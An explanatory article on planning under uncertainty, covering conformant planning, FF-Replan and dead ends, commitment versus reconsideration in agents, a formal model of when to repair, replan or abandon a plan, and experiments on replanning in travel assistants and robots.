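A conformant plan can remove uncertainty about the state without using any observations. Suppose a robot that can't see is somewhere in a corridor of five squares and has to reach the middle one. If it drives into an end wall, it stays where it is. After four moves left, it must be in the leftmost square, wherever it started. Two moves right then take it to the middle. This fixed plan always succeeds, but it takes six moves, while a robot that could see its position would need at most two.

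Many problems have no conformant plan, such as finding a file that could be in any of a hundred folders when the agent may open only one. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) extends conformant planning to problems with known probabilities, where a plan only has to succeed with a high enough probability.

Conformant and contingent planning can both be much harder than classical planning. Researchers usually compare them by how much time or memory the hardest cases need as the problem description grows. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially, although every known method can take exponential time. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 1999 that the conformant version is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed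 can grow exponentially. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that contingent planning with partial observations and uncertain effects is 2-EXP-complete, which means the time needed can grow as the exponential of an exponential.

| Kind of planning | What the agent observes | Form of the plan | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing, and it needs nothing | One sequence | PSPACE-complete |
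| Conformant | Nothing | One sequence for all cases | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent | The whole state | Branching | EXP-complete |
| Contingent | Part of the state | Branching | 2-EXP-complete |

Conformant planning is harder than classical planning because the planner has to track the set of states the agent might be in, rather than a single state. With ten yes/no facts, a classical planner searches among 1,024 possible states, while a conformant planner searches among about 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of states, a number with 309 digits. If the agent can see the whole state after every action, the planner can consider one state at a time. Finding one sequence that covers every case is therefore probably harder, in the worst case, than finding a branching plan for an agent that sees everything.

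Most problems that people want to solve are easier than the worst case, and planners use rules of thumb to search only a small part of the possibilities. Specialists still regard the more general methods as hard to use. In their tutorial slides, *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux use the example of a rover with problems such as slipping wheels, tracking failures and hardware faults. They call conformant planning "difficult & limited" and branching plans "very difficult". They also list drawbacks of replanning, including the processing power it needs, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends.

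### A planner that ignored probabilities

The first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, tested planners on problems where actions have several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Most entrants used those probabilities while planning, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored them once it had started to plan.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns a planning problem into a classical one by giving every action a single, certain outcome. The program passes this version to FF, a fast classical planner, and follows the resulting plan. When an action has an unexpected result, it runs FF again from the new state, repeating this until it reaches the goal.

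The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. This fails when an agent has to rely on an unlikely outcome. In one travel problem, each journey ends with an action that has a very small chance of working, so the agent has to keep trying. In the simplified problem, that action never works, so FF can't find a plan, and the winning version failed in all 30 trials.

A later version treats every possible outcome as a separate action that the planner can choose. It succeeded in all 30 trials of the travel problem, because FF could choose the outcome in which the journey is complete, and the agent then kept trying until that happened. The drawback is that FF plans as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives the example of an agent that wants a ball on the table. FF-Replan may have it put the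 ball on top of a cube, because the ball occasionally falls off onto the table.

FF-Replan didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and his colleagues ran both versions on that year's problems. There were nine families of 15 problems, and each problem was run 30 times. The later version had a higher overall success rate than any of the four official entrants, and came first in five families and second in the other four. The table compares it with the 2004 version and with FPG, the official winner. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

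| Problem family | Dead ends? | Later FF-Replan | 2004 FF-Replan | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 77% | 63% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Random | No | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Zeno (air travel) | No | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |
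| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 69% | 75% |

Averaged over all nine families, the later version succeeded in 77% of trials and FPG in 54%. The later version led by 37 points in the four families without dead ends (95% to 58%), but by only 12 points in the five with dead ends (62% to 50%).

Yoon and his colleagues attribute much of the result to the speed of FF and to competition problems that did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They do not conclude that probabilities are unimportant. In Blocksworld, for instance, the usual mishap is that a block falls on the table, and the agent can pick it up again. Even the high score in Tireworld, where a flat tyre can strand a car, was partly due to easy problems. Many didn't require a careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky on some of the others.

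The competition also doesn't measure how much capability agents lose by committing to a plan, because every planner received the new state after each action and could respond to it. It shows how well an agent can do when it replans but doesn't plan for risk in advance.

Replanning was often inefficient even where it worked. In Blocksworld, the later version averaged 73 actions in its successful trials, while a planner called FOALP solved every problem with about half as many. *POrTAL* (2025) illustrates why with a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. FF-Replan sends the robot straight to the desk, and if the cup isn't there, the robot has to come back to the kitchen. A planner that considers both possibilities would have it check the kitchen table on the way. FF-Replan also discards the old plan each time it replans, whereas plan repair would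 keep the part that still works. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) point out in *The Metrics Matter!* that discarding the old plan matters when other agents have based their plans on it.

An agent may also be unable to replan fast enough. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compares how long a planner takes to find a route in a changing environment with how long the route stays valid. Planning took only milliseconds, but on three maps, 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of routes had expired by the time the planner finished. An agent that replans whenever its route expires may never leave its starting point.

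### Dead ends

The 2004 results already showed that FF-Replan could do badly when mistakes were permanent. In one problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres at some stops or a route with none. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while another planner did so in all 30. One version modelled only the most likely outcomes, which did not include flat tyres, and the other could plan on outcomes without a flat.

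*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) sets out the conditions under which this kind of simplification loses important information, and calls problems that meet them "probabilistically interesting". A later blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), explains the conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing one action over another, when both could still lead to the goal.

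Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and chooses to climb down, because that plan is shorter. A planner that can pick any outcome makes the same choice. Both succeed 60% of the time, whereas calling for help always works. Replanning doesn't raise that success rate, because the only unexpected outcome is the fatal fall.

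Another way to simplify the problem is to penalize unlikely outcomes. The planner then chooses to call for help, but this method fails on other problems because it doesn't account for what happens after a failure. Suppose one action works 70% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another works half the time and is safe to repeat. The planner would choose the first, even though trying the second up to ten times would succeed 99.9% of the time.

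Triangle tireworld, which Little and Thiébaux also introduced, extends this to a longer journey. A car travels through a triangular network of roads, and each move may cause a flat tyre. Only some places have spares, and a car with a flat and no spare is stuck. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) describes the choice as between "fast but risky" and "safe but slow" behaviour. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses a version with a 50% chance of a flat per move, as a worst case for planners that head greedily for the goal. At that rate, a car on a direct five-move route with no spares arrives only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), because it has to avoid a flat on each of the first four moves. A car on a longer route with a spare at every stop always arrives.

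FF-Replan favours the short route because it plans as if it could choose to move without getting a flat. When a flat does occur, the car is stranded, so the planner needed to account for the risk at the first junction, before anything unexpected had happened.

In the earlier twenty-step task, where each step fails 5% of the time, an agent that couldn't recover succeeded 36% of the time. Suppose the agent can replan as often as it likes, but one failure in five is permanent. Each step then has a 1% chance of ending the task, so the best possible success rate is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If half of the failures are permanent, the limit is 60%. Replanning still helps a great deal, but the agent can only exceed these limits by choosing less dangerous steps before a permanent failure occurs.

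A fixed plan can include that kind of foresight. The person on the roof can decide in advance to call for help, wait for the ladder and climb down, and will succeed every time without changing the plan. FF-Replan, which can change its plan at any point, succeeds 60% of the time. For irreversible steps, such as sending a payment or deleting a file with no backup, the planner's knowledge of the risks can therefore matter more than its freedom to revise the plan.

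Foresight takes a lot of computation, however. *ASNets* (2019) used triangle tireworld to test two planners that account for probabilities, each with two search guides. All four combinations succeeded in 30 of 30 runs on a problem of size 4. At size 8, the best combination succeeded in 15, and at size 10 none succeeded more than once.

Limited foresight may be enough in some cases. Yoon and his colleagues added one step of lookahead to FF-Replan, using a technique called policy rollout. Before each move, the program simulates every available action several times, with FF-Replan choosing the moves that follow, and compares the average results. An action that often leads to a dead end then scores worse than one that rarely does, even though FF itself still ignores the probabilities. In a prototype test on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems, this improved on plain FF-Replan "by a significant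 margin".

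## When should an agent keep, repair or replace its plan?

An agent that may change its plan still has to decide when to do so. FF-Replan made a new plan after every unexpected outcome. In a 1987 book on intention, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave reasons to replan less readily. People have little time to think, and a plan saves some of it by settling a question. A traveller who has decided to fly on Friday can stop comparing flights and look for a hotel. Other people can also rely on the decision, such as a friend who offers to meet the flight. The traveller would lose both benefits by reconsidering the choice every hour.

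An agent that keeps its plan will sometimes follow one it would reject if it reconsidered, so Bratman left room for reconsideration. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed an agent that uses what they called filtering. It ignores new options that conflict with its current plan unless they look important enough to trigger an override.

A real agent has more reason to keep its plan when reconsidering would take more time and effort, and when others rely more on the plan. The ideal decision-maker of decision theory doesn't need a plan to filter its options, because it thinks instantly and without effort.

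### When thinking takes time

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying this problem. An agent moves around a grid, earns points by pushing tiles into holes, and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, even while the agent is planning. If the agent plans for too long, the hole it was heading for may disappear.

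*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents were tested in a simplified Tileworld, where they score points at holes that appear and disappear, and were judged by the share of available points they earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Bold agents did relatively better when planning took longer.

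Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. In the original, the agent had little to think about, because its only goal was to fill holes and every way of filling a hole earned the same score. In the new version, tiles that matched the shape of a hole earned more. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burned fuel faster, and it had to visit a station to refuel. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change in the environment, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

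The most committed agent had the higher average score at every speed, but the difference was modest, and it was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. The advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. In a faster world, options appear more often and the agent has less time to think, so ignoring them helps more. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity lowers its score more. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment did not raise scores further, and extra caution did not lower them further.

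In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents could win in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment but never did in Pollack's. One likely reason is that Pollack's filter lets important options through, so even a highly committed agent could respond to some of them. In both experiments, the value of commitment depended on how long it took to reconsider compared with how quickly the world changed. Shakey's planner needed minutes, but a program that uses a language model can now replan a trip in about five seconds. An office changes little in that time, so thinking time alone is a weak reason for such an agent to keep its plan.

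### Repair or a fresh start

When a plan has to change, the agent can write a new one or repair the damaged part. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that repair is not guaranteed to be less work, even though most of the plan already exists. They analyzed how hard it is to decide whether a new problem has a plan that keeps at least k steps of the old plan. If k is zero, this is the question of whether the new problem has a plan at all, so repair can't be easier than planning in the worst case. For classical planning problems in general, it is no harder either, since both are PSPACE-complete.

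For some restricted kinds of problem, however, repairing a plan is harder than making a new one. The time needed to find a new plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but deciding whether k old steps can stay is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This remains true even if the new problem differs from the old one by a single fact in the goal. The difficulty comes from working out which steps to keep. Nebel and Koehler concluded that an agent should insist on keeping as many steps as possible only when the steps themselves matter. An agent that just wants to save effort should reuse whatever parts of the old plan help.

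Worst cases are a poor guide to typical problems, and repair has done well in experiments. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared planning from scratch with a repair program based on LPG, an existing planner. It measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Replacing one room booking with another, for example, gives a distance of 2. The repair program preserved more of the old plan and could also produce a new one faster.

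*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) quotes measurements comparing plan repair with replanning. In one set of problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. In some cases, only 15% to 20% of the old plan survived replanning. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

A new plan that closely resembles the old one may still break commitments to other agents. Talamadupula and colleagues tested this on 48 simulated warehouse problems in which packages fell off their carriers and vehicles broke down. For each problem, they asked the same planner for any working plan, for the plan most similar to the old one, and for the plan that kept the most commitments to other agents, such as delivering a package to the worker who packs it. Planning without regard to the old plan was orders of magnitude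 faster than either alternative. The plans chosen for similarity kept more of the old actions but generally broke the most commitments. Even a small change can remove an action that another agent was relying on, and an action that stays in the plan may no longer have the promised result because the world has changed.

### A price on changing the plan

Tewari's paper combines these considerations in a formal model of when to repair a plan, when to replace it and when to give up. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possibly holding investments whose value the paper's themes could affect. Numerical checks of about 1.6 million cases of the basic model found no violations of its mathematical claims. These checks test the algebra but not whether the assumptions fit real agents, and Tewari ran no experiments on deployed agents.

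In the model, something breaks part of a plan that has n actions left. The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing the task to a person. The payoffs are:

repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n

replan: V − c_P − σ δ_P n

abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available. The basic model assumes that replanning always finds this plan. Δ(d) is how much less the repaired plan is worth. c_R(d) and c_P measure the computation that repair and replanning require. The distance between the new plan and the old one is δ_R(d)n for repair and δ_P n for replanning, and σ is the penalty per unit of distance. Tewari includes this penalty because people may have approved the old plan, or other agents may have built on it.

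The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to recheck. As d rises, repair takes more work, gives a worse result and changes more of the plan, while the value of replanning stays the same. The better choice therefore switches from repair to replanning at no more than one threshold. If replanning is worth less than abandoning the goal, the agent chooses between repair and abandonment.

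In Tewari's illustrative example, the choice between repair and replanning depends heavily on the penalty for changing the plan. The plan has 30 actions left and is worth 40, replanning itself carries a penalty of 3, and the new plan is at a distance of 24 from the old one. With no penalty for changes, repair is better until the agent has to recheck 32% of the plan. With a penalty of 0.25 per unit of distance, that threshold rises to 65%. Above about 0.67 per unit, repair is better however deep the damage is.

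### Serial and parallel plans

The depth of the damage depends on how the steps rely on one another. Let G be the graph of these dependencies, and let R(G) be the number of pairs of steps in which the later one depends on the earlier one, directly or through other steps. If one step breaks at random, the agent has to recheck that step and everything that depends on it. On average, this comes to

1 + R(G)/n

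steps. In a chain of four steps there are six such pairs, so the average is 1 + 6/4, or 2.5. Two separate chains of two steps have only two pairs, and the average is 1.5.

The next table applies the formula to two 30-step plans, using Tewari's illustrative costs. One is a single chain, and the other is six independent chains of five steps each.

| | One chain of 30 | Six chains of 5 |
|---|---|---|
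| Dependent pairs, R(G) | 435 | 60 |
| Average number of steps to recheck | 15.5 | 3 |
| Share of the plan, d | 52% | 10% |
| Repair, no price on changes | 34.3 | 39.4 |
| Replanning, no price on changes | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Repair, price 0.25 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Replanning, price 0.25 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

With no penalty for changing the plan, the agent should replan after average damage to the single chain but repair the plan with six short chains. With a penalty of 0.25, it should repair both. Damage to the single chain varies widely, because a break in the first step affects all 30 steps and a break in the last affects only one. With no penalty, replanning is better after a break in any of the first 21 steps, and repair is better after a break in any of the last nine. In the plan with six short chains, a single break never affects more than five steps, so repair is always better.

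The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, because a broken step may have a substitute that leaves later steps intact. If the usual room is taken but another is free at the same hour, the assistant can book that one and only has to change the room's name in the email to Ana. A cancelled flight is more likely to disrupt later steps, because the replacement may arrive too late for a museum visit that afternoon.

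### When planning is cheap

If changing the plan carries no penalty, the threshold for repair falls as replanning takes less effort. When replanning takes almost no effort, the agent should write a new plan after every disturbance, unless small repairs are also effortless. Its only reason to keep the old plan is then that others rely on it. Tewari expects language models to push agents towards such frequent replanning and recommends an explicit penalty for each change.

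The argument assumes that a new plan is the best one available, so it does not hold for agents that sometimes revise good plans into worse ones. In an extension of the model that allows for failed replanning, an unreliable planner is equivalent to one that uses more resources to replan.

The effect of penalizing plan changes also depends on how the penalty is calculated. If every change makes a person review the whole plan again, repair and replanning carry the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other, but it does have a reason to tolerate small problems and change nothing. The penalty favors repair only if it grows with the number of changes, as it would for a reviewer who reads just the differences. The warehouse experiment points to another problem, which is that a penalty on plan distance will often miss the commitments that matter. Penalizing each broken commitment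 would be closer to the purpose, but the agent would need to know who is relying on which step.

Tewari also considers repeated disruptions. If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch between its plan and the world, even though it would not choose that plan afresh. Repairs may also make a plan harder to adapt later, which Tewari calls "patch debt". If this debt grows large enough, the agent should stop repairing and write a new plan. In 22 of 25 simulated settings, more frequent disruptions made it worthwhile to tolerate a larger mismatch, because a repaired plan would soon break again. Pollack's committed agents likewise gained more from ignoring changes as the world changed faster, at least up to a point.

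Before choosing, an agent can spend effort checking how deep the damage to its plan is. This is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If the damage is almost always deep and replanning is better than giving up, the agent should replan without checking.

### Repairing travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) experimentally compares ways of revising a plan. Each test gives a program a traveller's request and an accepted itinerary, then makes a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Keeping the itinerary unchanged is never a solution, so the benchmark does not measure how much capability an agent loses when it is forbidden to revise its plan. Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 have a valid new itinerary, and in the other 125 the correct answer is that none exists. Another 200 cases, all solvable, have two or three disruptions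 at once.

The researchers tested three approaches:

- **Full replanning** uses one call to a language model to extract the traveller's requirements. A conventional solver then looks for a new itinerary without trying to keep it close to the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair** uses IPyHOPPER, one of the programs compared by Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*. It organises the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks, finds the action that fails and replans a task containing it. If that doesn't work, it moves up to a larger task. It does not use a language model.
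- **Local editing** asks a language model to add, replace or delete items in the itinerary directly, with a limited number of rounds for corrections.

The table shows the share of cases each method handled correctly and the average number of changes in its successful revisions. A different flight, hotel, attraction or similar item counts as a change.

| Method | Success, single disruption | Changes | Success, several disruptions | Changes |
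|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 6.6 | 85.5% | 9.1 |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 6.6 | 84.0% | 9.0 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Local editing, range over the same three models | 67.0–88.6% | 1.0 | 67.0–75.5% | 2.1–2.2 |

The best replanner and hierarchical repair differed by only one case out of 500 in how many single disruptions they fixed. But replanning kept only 65% of the original itinerary, while repair kept 93%. The gap in how much they kept is about the same in the 346 cases that both methods fixed, so it is not due to one method succeeding on easier trips.

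With several disruptions, replanning with Gemini led by four percentage points. Tewari says this fits the model, in which deep damage and a good planner favour replanning, but the evidence is thin. Both methods succeeded in 167 of the 200 cases, replanning alone in 19 and repair alone in 11. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Repair also ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures, so a time limit longer than five minutes might have narrowed the gap. Tewari knew of these results when writing the paper and did not fit the model's numbers to them, so they illustrate the theory but do not test a prediction.

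The choice of language model made a larger difference. With DeepSeek or Qwen, replanning did worse than hierarchical repair on both sets of cases. The solver was the same each time, so the models probably differed in how accurately they extracted the traveller's requirements. Repair avoids some of the risk of extraction errors because it starts from an itinerary that already met those requirements.

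A small repair can take more tokens, the units of text that language models process, than a new plan. With Gemini, local editing made about one change per successful case with a single disruption but used 17 times as many tokens as full replanning. With several disruptions, it used 42 times as many. In Tewari's basic model, by contrast, the effort needed for repair shrinks towards zero as the damage gets smaller. Yuan and colleagues caution that their three programs also differ in the feedback they receive, the alternatives they may consider and their budgets, so the results do not isolate the effect of repairing instead of replanning.

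Even if the four-point lead is real, it may not justify the extra changes. Across all cases with several disruptions, replanning made an average of about 6.4 more changes per case than hierarchical repair. If every change does the traveller the same harm, replanning is better only when that harm is below about 0.6% of the value of a working itinerary. A single change could easily do more harm than that to a traveller with non-refundable bookings or friends to meet along the way.

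An agent can also try repair first and replan only if the repair fails. Between them, hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini solved 197 of the 200 cases with several disruptions (98.5%). Repair alone would have been enough in 178 of those cases. The agent would have to recognise every failed repair to match that result, which is easy after a timeout but otherwise requires a reliable check of the finished itinerary. Some of the gain would come simply from having a second attempt.

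## How much do robots lose when they cannot replan?

A robot can commit to a task plan, which sets which objects it will handle and in what order, such as the apple first and then the lemon. It can also commit to a batch of small commands to its arm and gripper, often sent at 20 to 50 per second, and carry out the whole batch before using a new camera image. A robot that replans its task after every step can therefore still be slow to detect that the apple is rolling away. In experiments, robots have usually done better when they could replan the task, but they have often moved more successfully when they used new camera images less frequently.

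### Task plans

*Inner Monologue* (2022) was an early system that replanned with a language model. *AEROS* describes it as a planner that refines its plan using feedback from the environment. *AEROS* itself tests a simulated arm with a simpler planner that follows fixed rules. In the dumpling-making test described earlier, the arm sometimes misaligned the wrapper, and the 30-point loss from a static plan matched the failure rate that the experimenters had chosen.

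When the experimenters repeated the comparison on three tasks, with failure rates of 30%, 35% and 40%, the static plan succeeded in 72%, 63% and 51% of trials, while replanning succeeded in all of them. The static plan's results are all within sampling error of what we would expect if a single failure ruins the task.

Most of the loss occurred because the robot could not try again, as in the earlier retry calculation. In another experiment on the same three tasks, the robot kept its static plan but could retry a failed step or use a recovery action, such as resetting the wrapper. It succeeded in 94.3% of trials on average, so being unable to replan lowered the success rate by 5.7 percentage points instead of 38. Removing the recovery actions but keeping replanning lowered it more, by 8.3 points.

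The planner in these tests looked up the state of the world as a set of true-or-false facts. A robot has a harder job when it has to work out what went wrong from a camera image. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. When an action fails, the system gives the current image to a model that can process both pictures and text. The model describes the scene and the likely cause of the failure, explains how to fix it, and writes a new plan.

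To separate the effect of replanning from the quality of the first plan, the researchers gave every agent a plan that would be correct if nothing unexpected happened. They changed the scene, for example by leaving a microwave open so that the step "open the microwave" would fail, or made the robot drop blocks at random. When a step failed, an agent without replanning moved on to the next one. The table shows the share of episodes that succeeded.

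| Simulator | What goes wrong | No replanning | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, "seen" rooms | Objects start in an unexpected state | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| ALFRED, "unseen" rooms | Objects start in an unexpected state | 31.7% | 53.6% |
| VirtualHome | Containers start in an unexpected state | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| PyBullet, with GPT-4o | The robot drops blocks | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| PyBullet, with Gemini 1.5 Pro | The robot drops blocks | 19.0% | 86.0% |

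The fixed plan's 50% success rate in VirtualHome follows from the design of the test. The plan always worked in unchanged scenes and never in changed ones, and each kind made up half of the episodes. Replanning raised success in the changed scenes from zero to about 88%. If only a tenth of the scenes had changed, the fixed plan would have succeeded 90% of the time and replanning would have added about nine points instead of 44. In ALFRED, the agents completed only about 75% of tasks even in unchanged scenes, because of hidden objects and simulator faults, so scene changes did not cause some of the remaining failures there.

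Being allowed to replan helped little unless the robot could tell what had happened. In VirtualHome, a version that was told only that an action had failed, without seeing the image, succeeded in 50.0% of episodes, the same as with a fixed plan. A version that saw the image but had to write the new plan in a single step reached 52.0%. With a small model, LLaMA-3.2-11b, the full system also reached only 52.0%, and the share of individual goals it met fell from 86% to 74%, so some of its revisions did harm. The measured loss from a fixed plan therefore depends on how well the system it is compared with can replan. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably widen the gap.

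To replan, a robot also has to notice that a step has failed. Pchelintsev and colleagues use a separate checker to decide whether each step worked, and they tested the effect of checker errors in ALFRED's unseen rooms. Replanning raised success from 31.7% to 46.8% when the checker was wrong about 2.5% of the time, and from 13.0% to 20.5% when it was wrong 15% of the time. The robot therefore did better with the more accurate checker and no replanning than with the less accurate checker and replanning.

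On a real robot arm, the system replanned successfully in 15 of 18 series of trials, though there was no comparison without replanning. In one of them, the robot had to remove an apple and a lemon from a table, but its object detector mistook a green pear for the apple. The gripper failed to lift the pear, so the system retried the step. After the pear turned slightly, the model recognised that it was not an apple and dropped that step from the plan.

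### Moving without looking

Engineers have long used receding-horizon control for robot motion. The controller plans a movement over a short window, carries out the first part, takes new measurements and plans again. The best-known version, model predictive control, uses an explicit model of how the robot moves and often carries out only one step of each plan.

Many robots that learn from human demonstrations use a trained policy, a program that turns observations into actions, to output a sequence of actions called a chunk. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) call the length of the chunk the prediction horizon. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. Their tests on real robots used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction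 and outputs movements. Each chunk had 50 actions and covered one second. Robots commonly carry out about half of a chunk before switching, which here means half a second of movement on one plan.

A longer execution horizon keeps the robot's behaviour consistent. Suppose some demonstrators reached over an obstacle and others reached under it. A policy that has learned both may switch between them mid-motion, and the arm may hesitate or hit the obstacle. Carrying out more of each chunk gives the policy fewer chances to switch, but it also makes the robot react late. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) gives real-robot examples of both problems. A robot stacking cubes with an execution horizon of 5 grasped a cube but stalled before moving it. With a horizon of 50, it missed the grasp and carried on anyway.

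*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Ibn Hamid et al., 2024) measured this trade-off on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The study used the same policy throughout and added random noise to the robot's movements.

| Noise | Carries out each chunk without looking | Looks after every action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| Moderate | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| High | 13.0% | 29.5% |

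Committing to each chunk raised success by 15 points without noise but lowered it by 16.5 points with high noise. The paper's theoretical analysis explains the difference. Near the end of a long chunk, the robot is acting on an old image, but it is still following the strategy it chose when it saw that image. In a predictable world, it can infer the present from the old image and the actions it has taken since, so it loses little by not checking a new one. Noise makes this inference unreliable, and recent images become more valuable than sticking to one strategy.

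The researchers also built a method that lets the robot observe its surroundings after every action but switch strategies less often. It generates many candidate chunks and favors those close to the previous one, which works like the penalty for changing a plan in Tewari's model. It also favors candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained policy and differ from that of a poorly trained one. On Push-T, the method raised the success rate of the robot that observed after every action to 54.4% without noise and 45.3% with moderate noise. Without noise, carrying out whole chunks still worked better.

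Other studies disagree about the best execution horizon. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026), a small robot model succeeded on 75.9% of attempts at LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, when it took a new observation after every action, 71.0% when it did so every 25 actions, and 53.9% every 50. By contrast, *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that a different model's success on ten LIBERO tasks rose from 16.0% to 40.0% as the horizon increased from 2 to 15. In *When to Switch* (2026), a horizon of 10 was best, with 34.4% success, compared with 30.5% at 5 and 33.0% at 20. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) also reports that success rises and then falls as the horizon increases.

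These differences depend partly on the policy, because a policy that predicts further ahead more accurately loses less when the robot acts without looking. In the study with the small robot model, changing the design of the component that generates actions made no real difference when the robot looked after every action, but at a horizon of 50 it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 14.5 points.

### Why looking less often can help

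An ideal decision-maker would never do better by ignoring new images, so any benefit from ignoring them points to a weakness in the policy. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that the main weakness is a lack of memory. Most of these policies receive only the last one or two images, while the people they imitate remember what they have been doing. If a demonstrator pauses before grasping an object, a policy that receives only two images cannot determine how long it has paused and may never move on. A chunk of actions that covers the whole pause solves this problem because it already contains the rest of the behaviour.

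They tested this idea on four simulated tasks: assembling furniture, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best at a middle execution horizon (the number of actions carried out before the next observation). With very short horizons, they repeated the same alignment movement until time ran out or switched between goals. In the kitchen, for example, a robot approaching a light switch suddenly turned towards a knob and hit it. Policies trained on demonstrations from automated controllers, whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, did best with a new observation after every action, or nearly every action. In the furniture task, adding humanlike pauses and repeated movements to the automated demonstrations made a longer horizon better again.

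Giving the policy more memory had the opposite effect and shortened the best horizon. In the furniture task, policies given 16 or 20 past images did best with a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 automated demonstrations that included the humanlike behaviour, the best long-memory policies succeeded 93.2% of the time with horizons below 4, while the best two-image policy reached 90.6% with a horizon of 6. On two real tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a tight bag, increasing the number of images from two to eight reduced the best horizon from 8 actions to 2. Each of those settings had only 20 trials.

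More memory does not always help, because the policy also has to learn which past details matter. Liu and colleagues found that a longer history could make a policy worse on Push-T, where they had 206 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues found that long-memory policies trained on 200 automated demonstrations still did poorly at the shortest horizons, but with 1,000 demonstrations they did best at those horizons.

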